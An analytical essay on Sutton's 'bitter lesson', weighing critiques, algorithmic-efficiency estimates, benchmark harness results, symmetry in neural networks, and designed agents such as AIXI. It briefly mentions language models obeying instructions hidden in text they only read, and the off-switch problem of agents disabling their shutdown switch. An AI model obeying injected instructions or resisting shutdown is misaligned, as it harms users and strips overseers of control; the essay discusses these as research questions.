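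Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It was not given the rules and did not use tree search. He suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo's success came partly from its extra structure. No published experiment backed his suspicion, but it was reasonable.

Part of the argument no longer holds. MuZero, a later system, learned its own model of each game and mastered the board games and 57 Atari games with the same algorithm, which showed that looking ahead doesn't require built-in rules. But MuZero kept the tree search, so Marcus's main example still holds.

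But search is also one of the two methods Sutton recommends. In Marcus's terms, Sutton warns against building in much innate knowledge (k) or representational structure (r), but does not object to any amount of work on algorithms (a). Marcus shows that "tabula rasa" was a poor description of AlphaGo Zero, but Sutton's lesson does not depend on that description.

Marcus also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, as does *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems, so an algorithm can do well only by making assumptions that suit the problems it is used on. Designers must therefore assume something, but the theorem does not prove that they must assume something about chess in particular. The average includes countless problems with no pattern at all, unlike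 real problems, and a weak assumption that fits most real problems may be enough.

Two years later, Marcus (2020) raised a different objection in *The Next Decade in AI*. He pointed out that Sutton's examples come from closed-ended domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition. Common sense is open-ended, and he argued that computation alone gives unreliable results there. He tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Given another in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Marcus predicted that systems that do not reason over detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

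That prediction has fared poorly if it means that designers must supply the structure. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Sutton that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their developers achieved this mainly through more training and better training methods, without hand-building a model of frogs or dry cleaners. Mathematics has checkable answers, though, which makes it less open-ended than interpreting a news story. Marcus's complaint about reliability also holds in a milder form, since current language models still make factual errors and sometimes obey instructions hidden in text they were only supposed to read.

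### Nielsen: how long is "ultimately"?

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen accepts more of the lesson than Brooks or Marcus does. He objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's statement that general methods are ultimately the most effective. It could mean in five years or in a hundred, so the statement doesn't help researchers decide what to work on over the next five to ten. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, when the best approach was a hybrid of expert features and massive search.

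The guess is plausible. A self-taught program in 1997 would have lacked the almost 13 doublings of computing power that separate Deep Blue from AlphaGo, so anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to hire grandmasters.

Sutton's essay does not resolve this difficulty, because nobody knows beforehand how false a structured method's assumptions are. But a researcher can run both methods at several scales and see which improves faster. Knowing this is more useful than knowing which is ahead today, if the trend at small scale continues at large scale.

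Nielsen also thinks Sutton chose his field too narrowly. Nobody builds an operating system or a pocket calculator by training a neural network. Human insight into algorithms has contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster chips have. Nielsen thinks anyone who replies that these are not AI problems is ruling out the counterexamples by definition.

Language models have since become useful programmers, and Patel told Sutton that engineers increasingly like the way coding agents structure a program. But the agents write ordinary code, and a calculator written by a language model still adds by exact rules. Learning has begun to replace the programmer here, but the program still works the same way. The rules of arithmetic are also exactly true, so a calculator that follows them has no errors that more computation could expose.

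### Do language models fit the lesson?

Many language model developers regard their models as the bitter lesson's greatest success. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's essay has become almost a "biblical text" among these developers. He says they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from added compute without further work.

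Sutton is not sure that language models qualify as an example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but also put in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can get more data by acting, while the supply of human text is limited.

Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model cannot check whether it is right. It learns what a person would say in a given situation. Once it is talking to a user, nothing in the conversation shows which reply was correct, and the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that Sutton helped to found, a system tries actions and receives rewards, so it always has a standard to check itself against.

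Patel asked why developers could not start with human text and add experience later. Sutton granted that this was not bad in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people become locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgement limits performance when a person rates each action in advance, because the person will not reward a strategy if she fails to see its merits. They want rewards that measure consequences instead, such as a student's exam results for a tutoring system. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and he and Sutton also explain why reinforcement learning lost ground to language models after AlphaZero. It worked in simulators with one precise reward but did not extend to open-ended problems. Human text covered a huge variety of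 tasks, but the systems trained on it lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with software that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from experience, but it also supports Patel, since AlphaProof started from human work and was not held back by it. Silver and Sutton's own proposal also includes human judgement, since they suggest that a user could choose the goal and give feedback on the results. A neural network would turn measurements of the world into a reward that suits that goal.

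Karpathy agrees with Sutton that people are involved at every stage of training a modern language model. People wrote the text, and they curate the examples for later training and adjust the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. But he doubts that anyone has a purer method that works outside games like Go, which is very simple compared with the real world. Animals, which Sutton offers as the model to follow, do not start from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do by trying random muscle movements. Evolution did most of that training. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use internet text to give a network a reasonable starting point, a stage Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He concludes that language models fit the lesson "practically", if not in its ideal form. In a follow-up episode, *Some thoughts on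 the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel similarly called imitation continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it.

Marcus took the interview as support for his own side. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he says he and Sutton largely agree about what is wrong with language models. But Marcus would fix them by adding innate constraints and symbolic reasoning, while Sutton would rely more on reinforcement learning. Sutton's doubts about language models therefore don't support putting designed structure back in.

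The computer scientist Anna Rogers thinks language models may be evidence against the lesson. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), she distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge lose to methods relying on computation. She considers the hard reading implausible and asks whose knowledge the soft reading refers to. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of researchers, which leaves a loophole for the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training data.

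Rogers traces the confusion to Sutton's use of games. A chess program can generate as many games as it likes, in whatever positions it needs to study, and the rules determine every result. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Developers now select training data by testing which mixtures raise scores on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. The method covers common patterns well but misses rare ones, and developers don't know which.

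Rogers doesn't think model-generated text solves the problem. In her slides for the conference, she argues that such text can improve a model's grasp of form, such as how a summary should look, but can't supply the facts in the summary. AlphaProof is an exception, because its proof checker could confirm that a new proof was correct without human help. The same may be true of much of programming, where a system can test its code by running it. But no automatic checker can verify how a particular dialect uses a word or what a community believes. A model can learn these things only from people, so Rogers's argument is convincing for that kind of knowledge.

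Language models fit the 2019 version of the lesson but not the stricter version Sutton gave in the interview, at least in the stage where they learn from human text. In the 2019 version, the mistake is to write one's own understanding into the system. Developers don't do that when they train a model on text, because the model has to find the patterns itself. In the interview, Sutton added that the supply of data should also grow with computation, and the supply of human text does not.

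The stricter version is also hard to refute. As long as language models lead, they show the power of learning at scale. If something overtakes them, Sutton says, that will be "another instance of the bitter lesson". A real test would give the same compute to a system that learned only from experience and to one that began from human text. If the second kept its lead as compute grew, Sutton's prediction would be wrong. So far the leading systems are of the second type. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, credits both pre-training on large bodies of existing data and reinforcement learning.

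### How much progress came from ideas?

Sutton gave researchers another kind of credit in the interview. When Patel suggested that someone must have shaped a network that generalises well, Sutton replied, "Humans did it." In his view, the training procedure only finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, and researchers keep adjusting the design until the solution also works on new ones. This is close to Brooks's position, and it raises the question of how much researchers have contributed.

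One way to measure the contribution of human ideas is algorithmic efficiency, the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go and several other computing problems, in which gains from algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace regarded her figures as optimistic, because people tend to study problems where progress is fast.

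The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year, and reports that training compute grows fivefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and produced estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

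Growth in what researchers call effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. Their contributions are therefore compared using logarithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, efficiency accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency grows anywhere from two- to sixfold, its share ranges from 30% to 53%. Taken at face value, these figures favour Brooks, because between a third and a half of the progress came from people having better ideas.

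Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason not to take estimates of algorithmic progress at face value. They tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To do this, they removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. With generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total came to about 76.

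They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, which was far less than the largest training runs used, gives a factor in the hundreds. That accounts for most of the missing efficiency.

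| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

A newer method's advantage over an older one can grow with compute if its error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the older method's error (above the minimum that no method can beat) is C^(−α) when it uses compute C, and the newer method's error is C^(−β), with β larger than α. The newer method needs only C^(α/β) to match the older one, so it saves a factor of C^(1 − α/β) in compute. If α is three quarters of β, the saving is the fourth root of C, so it becomes ten times as large whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. If α equals β, the exponent is zero and the saving does not grow with compute, which is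 what Gundlach and colleagues found for most of the improvements since 2017.

An idea that produces large gains only at scale is good evidence for Sutton's argument, even though people had to think of it. At small scale the transformer was a modest improvement, and without the growth in compute it would have stayed one. It became valuable by making better use of computation, the quality Sutton tells researchers to look for. It also contains no theory of language. The second change in the table, a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data, has even less to do with language. If most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, much of the 30% to 53% that seems to come from ideas would not exist without the growth in compute.

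However, the result counts against the hard reading. A laboratory that had kept LSTMs and only bought more chips would have needed 352 times the compute by 2023, which is more than three and a half years of growth at five times a year. That delay is serious, but not permanent if the growth continues. If the LSTM improves more slowly with scale, the delay lengthens every year.

These estimates are fragile. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends the curves to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, so a small error in the slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so LSTMs may perform better than these experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, where Rogers would expect much of the human contribution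 to be. They cite one study that claims a tenfold gain for its own carefully built dataset, but most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

Their work also complicates the advice to compare rates of improvement at small scale. A method that improves faster with scale can look unimpressive or even lose in a small experiment, so researchers may need a lot of compute to find out which ideas are good. This partly answers Nielsen, but also confirms Brooks's fear that the approach favours very large companies.

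### The same model with two harnesses

A test from September 2026 shows how much design outside the model can matter. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information about the game and manages its memory.

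ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with this second harness.

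Critics of the lesson can cite the 37-point difference, because it came from engineering around the model, with no further training. The better result also cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so a better memory raised the score more than extra reasoning did. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) provides similar evidence from an earlier contest, where networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training became competitive on the benchmark's puzzles. The contest's main theme was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its program for a puzzle in response to feedback.

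Sutton's supporters can answer that none of this engineering contains knowledge about the games. A refinement loop is a form of search. Preserving a model's reasoning lets it keep the results of computation that it would otherwise have to repeat, and on the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter. Designing a general memory follows Sutton's advice, while telling the model which objects in a game are dangerous would go against it.

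Supporters can also compare models on the same harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, 55 points below Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserved reasoning and compression tripled the earlier model's scores. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below Astra's score without the adapter. On these figures, changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. But OpenAI does not say how much of Astra's improvement came from more compute and how much from better training methods, so the 55-point gap can't be attributed to scale alone.

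ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus had argued that reliable intelligence needs such structured internal models, so Astra's success with them counts in his favour. But he also wanted researchers to put human knowledge and cognitive models back at the centre of AI design, whereas Astra built its models of these games itself.

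## Symmetry in neural networks: does correct structure survive scale?

When a chess program with hand-written rules lost to one that had learned, its rules may have been false or only unnecessary. Symmetry makes a cleaner test because many physical symmetries, which are changes that leave the relevant facts the same, are known to be exact. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy. If an assumption like this stops being worth building in as compute grows, the reason can't be that it is false.

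Symmetry also appeals to people who like mathematical elegance, and Sutton lists it among the things designers should leave systems to discover. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay on mathematics in machine learning, grants that over the past decade mathematically principled networks brought only marginal improvements, while larger training runs produced capabilities that existing theory had not predicted.

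### Building a symmetry in, or teaching it

A network is equivariant to a set of transformations, such as rotations, if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, write this condition as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f is the network, x is the input and g is any of the transformations. For example, if an equivariant network predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, rotating the molecule by 90 degrees rotates the predicted forces by 90 degrees. For a quantity that rotation does not affect, such as energy, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x), which researchers call invariance.

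Convolution follows from applying this condition to shifts. A layer that turns a row of n pixels into n outputs, with a separate weight from every pixel to every output, has n² weights, or a million for a row of 1,000 pixels. If shifting the picture by one pixel must shift the outputs by one place, then the weight from pixel 6 to output 5 must equal the weight from pixel 7 to output 6, and so on along the row. Each weight then depends only on the pixel's distance and direction from the output, so only 1,999 distinct weights remain.

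Convolution also assumes locality, meaning that each output depends only on nearby pixels. This leaves a handful of weights. With two weights, −1 and 1, each output is a pixel minus its left-hand neighbour. The row 0 0 1 1 1 gives 0 1 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. Moving the edge one pixel to the right gives the row 0 0 0 1 1 and the output 0 0 1 0, so the mark moves with the edge.

The alternative is data augmentation, in which designers leave the network unconstrained and train it on randomly shifted or rotated copies of the examples until it learns the symmetry. People still have to know the symmetry, but they put it into the data, much as Brooks said they do with labels. Augmentation works with any network, but the network learns the symmetry only approximately. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested augmentation on pictures in which each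 object changed size independently, and found that it helped but was "not reliable enough to guarantee equivariance".

### Photographs

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) removed most of the assumptions built into convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, they cut each picture into square patches and gave them to a standard transformer as if they were words. The network, called a vision transformer, had to learn from scratch how the patches were positioned relative to one another.

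Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks and concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The team then trained on samples of a private Google collection of 303 million pictures. A vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. On the whole collection, vision transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute to reach the same performance.

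The network relearned some of the spatial structure that had been removed from its design. It learned a code for each image patch's position, and the codes were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches, as convolution does.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that convolution is the slightly false structure here, though the result looks like the crossing curves in the invented example. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that redesigned convolutional networks matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size, even after large-scale pre-training. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with a transformer's attention and matched the accuracy of a leading vision transformer, ViT-G/14, with 1.5 times less computation.

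Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) complained in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many papers had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks. They trained a purely convolutional family, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared the results with published ones for vision transformers. The table gives their estimates of pre-training time on the same type of chip.

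| Network | Design | Pre-training, core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

This is a tie, with some reservations. NFNets run better on that type of chip than on others, and the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the image dataset. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, which may hide differences between networks this accurate.

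Smith and colleagues say their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and compute mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is fair, but the result goes against Sutton's claim that the gains from built-in structure level off. The convolutional networks kept improving over the whole range tested. Convolution stopped being an advantage but did not become a handicap, even though its assumption that position doesn't matter is not quite true of photographs, in which the sky is usually at the top.

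### Proteins

Rotation is an exact symmetry of molecules, so building it into a network introduces no false assumption. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, relied on this symmetry. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* lists "a new equivariant attention architecture" among its innovations. According to the review *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, the network represents each amino acid as a small triangle of atoms. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and the network moves and rotates them into place.

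AlphaFold 2 also contained structure that had little to do with rotation. It kept a table of relations between every pair of amino acids and revised each entry using the relations of both members to a third amino acid. Its designers called these revisions triangle updates.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a successor to AlphaFold 2 that also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariance and used an ordinary network with data augmentation instead. A 2026 review, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, reports that they also simplified the main module. But Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleFold* that AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and a form of the triangle operations.

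So the developers dropped the exact symmetry and kept the messier knowledge about proteins. They would have done the reverse if the truth of an assumption decided whether it was kept. The reason is probably that rotation is easy to teach. Three angles specify any rotation, and a computer can produce rotated copies with very little computation. New examples of how amino acids constrain one another are much harder to produce.

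SimpleFold, from a group at Apple, also removes the pair table and the triangle updates. It uses standard transformer blocks with up to 3 billion parameters and learns rotation from randomly rotated examples. On CASP14, a set of difficult proteins, it scored 0.720 on a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.845 for AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 2 also looks up related proteins, which SimpleFold does not, so the gap does not measure the value of AlphaFold's geometry. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it keeps the pair table but, like SimpleFold, gets its information about the sequence from a language model trained on proteins. ESMFold scored 0.701 on CASP14, below SimpleFold, but on an easier set it scored 0.853 to SimpleFold's 0.837.

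The general design therefore performs about as well as a structured one with similar inputs, but its training relied on structured systems. Only about 2% of SimpleFold's training structures came from experiments. The rest, nearly 9 million, were predictions by earlier models, including the structured AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold.

### Small molecules

The same Apple group had already tried this on smaller molecules. A drug-like molecule can bend into several stable shapes, called conformers, and chemists want to predict them from a diagram of its atoms and bonds. Earlier systems used equivariant networks or modelled the angles at which bonds twist. In *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) instead trained a general-purpose network, MCF, to predict atomic positions directly. MCF beat the previous best system, Torsional Diffusion, and improved as they enlarged it from 13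 to 242 million parameters.

A year later, Hassan, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) responded in *ET-Flow* with a small equivariant network. In the table, precision is the share of predicted shapes that closely match a real one, and recall is the share of real shapes that closely match a predicted one.

| System | Equivariant? | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion | Yes | – | 55.2% | 72.7% |
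| MCF, small | No | 13 million | 57.4% | 79.4% |
| MCF, large | No | 242 million | 66.8% | 84.7% |
| ET-Flow | Yes | 8.3 million | 74.4% | 79.5% |

ET-Flow's predictions were more often right than those of the large MCF, which has about 29 times as many parameters, but the large MCF found more of the possible shapes. Hassan and colleagues also used a newer training method for ET-Flow and built in the assumption that bonded atoms lie close together, so its accuracy can't be attributed to equivariance alone.

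To find out why MCF worked without equivariance, the Apple researchers rotated each training molecule once, by a different amount, and left the test molecules alone. Performance fell, whereas rotating all the training molecules by the same amount had hardly mattered. This suggests that the simulations behind the data had placed molecules in a preferred orientation and that MCF had relied on it, which an equivariant network can't do. When the researchers gave every molecule a fresh random rotation on each pass through the data, MCF lost only a little recall, and a larger version recovered most of the loss. Scale could thus make up for the missing symmetry, but the headline comparison had given MCF an unfair advantage.

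### Separate answers for data and compute

None of these comparisons changes the symmetry alone, but Brehmer and colleagues came closer by comparing a standard transformer with an equivariant one designed to resemble it as closely as possible. They simulated rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained the networks to predict the objects' next positions from two earlier moments. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, along with the direction of gravity, does not change the physics.

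One series of experiments fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network did better than the standard one, especially with few examples. But training the standard network on randomly transformed copies of the examples taught it the symmetry, and with enough passes through the data it did just as well from the same number of distinct examples.

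In the other series the networks had practically unlimited data, and compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Here the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's at every budget. Augmentation could not close this gap, since it makes no difference when a network sees each example only once. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves, in which L is the error and C the compute:

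- standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

By the first formula, the standard network needs 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much compute to halve its error. The compute used in frontier training runs grows by that factor in about 19 months. If the fitted exponents are exact, the equivariant network's lead shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves cross near 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiments. But the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap, so the curves could equally well be parallel, as they were for the exactly true structure in the invented example. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results on atomic forces also suggest that the advantage lasts.

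The thirteenfold saving may also be smaller in practice, because laboratories pay for the time their chips are running, and Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations. They warn that two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant network was among those that left the chips partly idle, though better software might fix that.

The standard network also had some physics built in, because Brehmer and colleagues made both networks move each object as a rigid whole. This had improved results substantially in early trials. Their experiment therefore shows, on one task, what one exact symmetry adds to a network that already has other correct structure.

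### Lattice field theory

Physicists say general networks barely work on one problem in lattice field theory, which replaces space and time with a grid. The task is to generate many random configurations of a field on the grid, each with the probability that the theory assigns. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who called such problems "~hopeless with traditional deep learning" unless the designer enforces the symmetries. Cranmer suggested that learning without them takes much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and said the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically".

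The size of the symmetry may explain why this case differs from proteins. In the theory of quarks, a physicist can apply a separate transformation at every point of the grid without changing the physics, and each takes eight numbers to specify. A tiny grid with four points along each of four dimensions has 256 points, so a combined transformation takes 2,048 numbers, while rotating a molecule takes three. With ten settings for each number, a thousand examples cover the molecule's rotations, but the grid would need 10²⁰⁴⁸, far too many for augmentation to supply. A network might still learn that the symmetry acts separately at each point, and would then need far fewer examples, so Cranmer was right to put a question mark after "exponentially".

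His and Rezende's remarks are informal expert judgements, unsupported by a controlled comparison at several scales. Rezende also listed protein folding among the fields that had advanced by combining symmetries with learning, but AlphaFold 3's developers later found that they didn't need built-in rotational symmetry.

### What decides the outcome

An exact symmetry of the physics may not be a symmetry of the training data, as the preferred orientation in the MCF experiment shows. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) reports the resulting trade-off in networks that learn to draw samples from probability distributions. A network equivariant to changes of scale did somewhat worse than an ordinary one on the family of problems used in training, but generalised better to modified ones. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network had learned the family's typical scale, which hurt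 its performance when the family changed. Tests on familiar problems can therefore understate the value of a true symmetry, just as they hid the weakness of ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

The value of built-in symmetry also depends on how hard training data is to get. In a 2022 result cited in slides from a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, NequIP, an equivariant network that predicts the forces between atoms, outperformed existing models with up to 1,000 times less training data. Each training example can require a demanding quantum-chemical calculation, so needing fewer examples helps much more here than it would help a company that already has 4 billion labelled photographs.

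Constraints can also make a network harder to train. Training moves through the space of possible weights in small steps, and a constraint removes some of the routes. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes an analysis in which the symmetries of the constraint and of the network together lock certain regions of that space in place. Training can settle in one of these regions even when it doesn't contain the right answer. The effects of a constraint can also be hard to predict, as ET-Flow shows. Some molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, which a network that respects mirror reflection can't tell apart. Hassan and colleagues tried a version that respected only rotations, so it could learn handedness. Its precision was 67.3%, compared with 74.4% for a version that kept the mirror symmetry and flipped any wrong-handed molecules afterwards.

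Hardware may matter most to a laboratory choosing a design. Equivariant operations slowed Torsional Diffusion so much that MCF gave better results for the same running time at every size tested. Part of this disadvantage exists because engineers have spent years fitting chips and software to the standard transformer and far less time fitting them to equivariant models. A correct structure can lose for this reason at any scale until chips and software are fitted to it too.

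## How the bitter lesson counts against designed agents in alignment

Some laboratories leave the symmetries of molecules out of their neural networks, even though physicists know those symmetries exactly. Nobody knows nearly as precisely how a capable mind is organised, yet theory-driven alignment research has often started by specifying an agent part by part and then asking what would make it safe. If the bitter lesson applies to agents as it did to chess programs, some of this research is about machines that nobody will build.

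### A separate place for the goal

The basic design has three parts. A world model gives the probability of each outcome of each possible action. A utility function scores how good each outcome is. A planner then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a park and arrive on time, with a 1% chance of injuring someone, or take the road and arrive late. If its utility function assigns 10 to arriving on time, 5 to arriving late and 0 to an injury, the park scores 10 and the road scores 5, so the robot takes the park. If the designers change the value of an injury to −1,000, the park's expected score drops to 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0, and the robot takes the road. The designers can make this change without touching the world model or planner. Because the goal is a separate component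 in such an agent, aligning the agent means giving it the right utility function.

Early work in agent foundations, the branch of theory-driven alignment that studies idealised agents mathematically, often assumed that an agent has a utility function its designers can specify. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nate Soares and colleagues tried to add something to a given utility function so that the agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. At best, the additions made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

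### AIXI

The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes nothing about the agent's environment except that it is computable, meaning roughly that a computer program could generate it. AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. Its life lasts m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice in cycle k in one line, written here with parentheses to show what each maximum or sum ranges over:

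aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given AIXI's actions, would produce exactly the past it has experienced and the future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. This is a precise form of the preference for simple explanations. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end of AIXI's life. The alternating sums and maxima are the planner. Each sum averages over what AIXI might perceive next, and each maximum picks the best action in reply, much as a chess program alternates between the opponent's moves and its own.

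To see how AIXI learns, suppose it has pressed a button twice and received a reward of 1 each time, and only two programs fit this history. A 10-bit program rewards every press, and a 15-bit program rewards only the first two. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI expects a reward on the third press with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If no reward comes, AIXI discards the shorter program and relies on the longer one.

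AIXI complicates the view that the bitter lesson counts against elegance, because it is one of the neatest theories in AI and yet relies wholly on search and learning, as Sutton recommends. It contains no knowledge of objects, space or language. It learns by discarding programs that contradict its experience, and Hutter describes its planning as a deep tree search through its entire life. Hutter also agrees with Sutton that human intelligence is probably messy. He claims that ideal rational behaviour has a short description, and both men could be right.

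No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, which Hutter called its "major drawback" in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He also constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t. Its computation time is of the order t·2^l, so each additional bit of program length doubles that time. At the pace at which frontier compute grows, a laboratory could increase the program length by one bit every 5.2 months. A method can therefore rely entirely on search and learning and still gain almost nothing from more compute.

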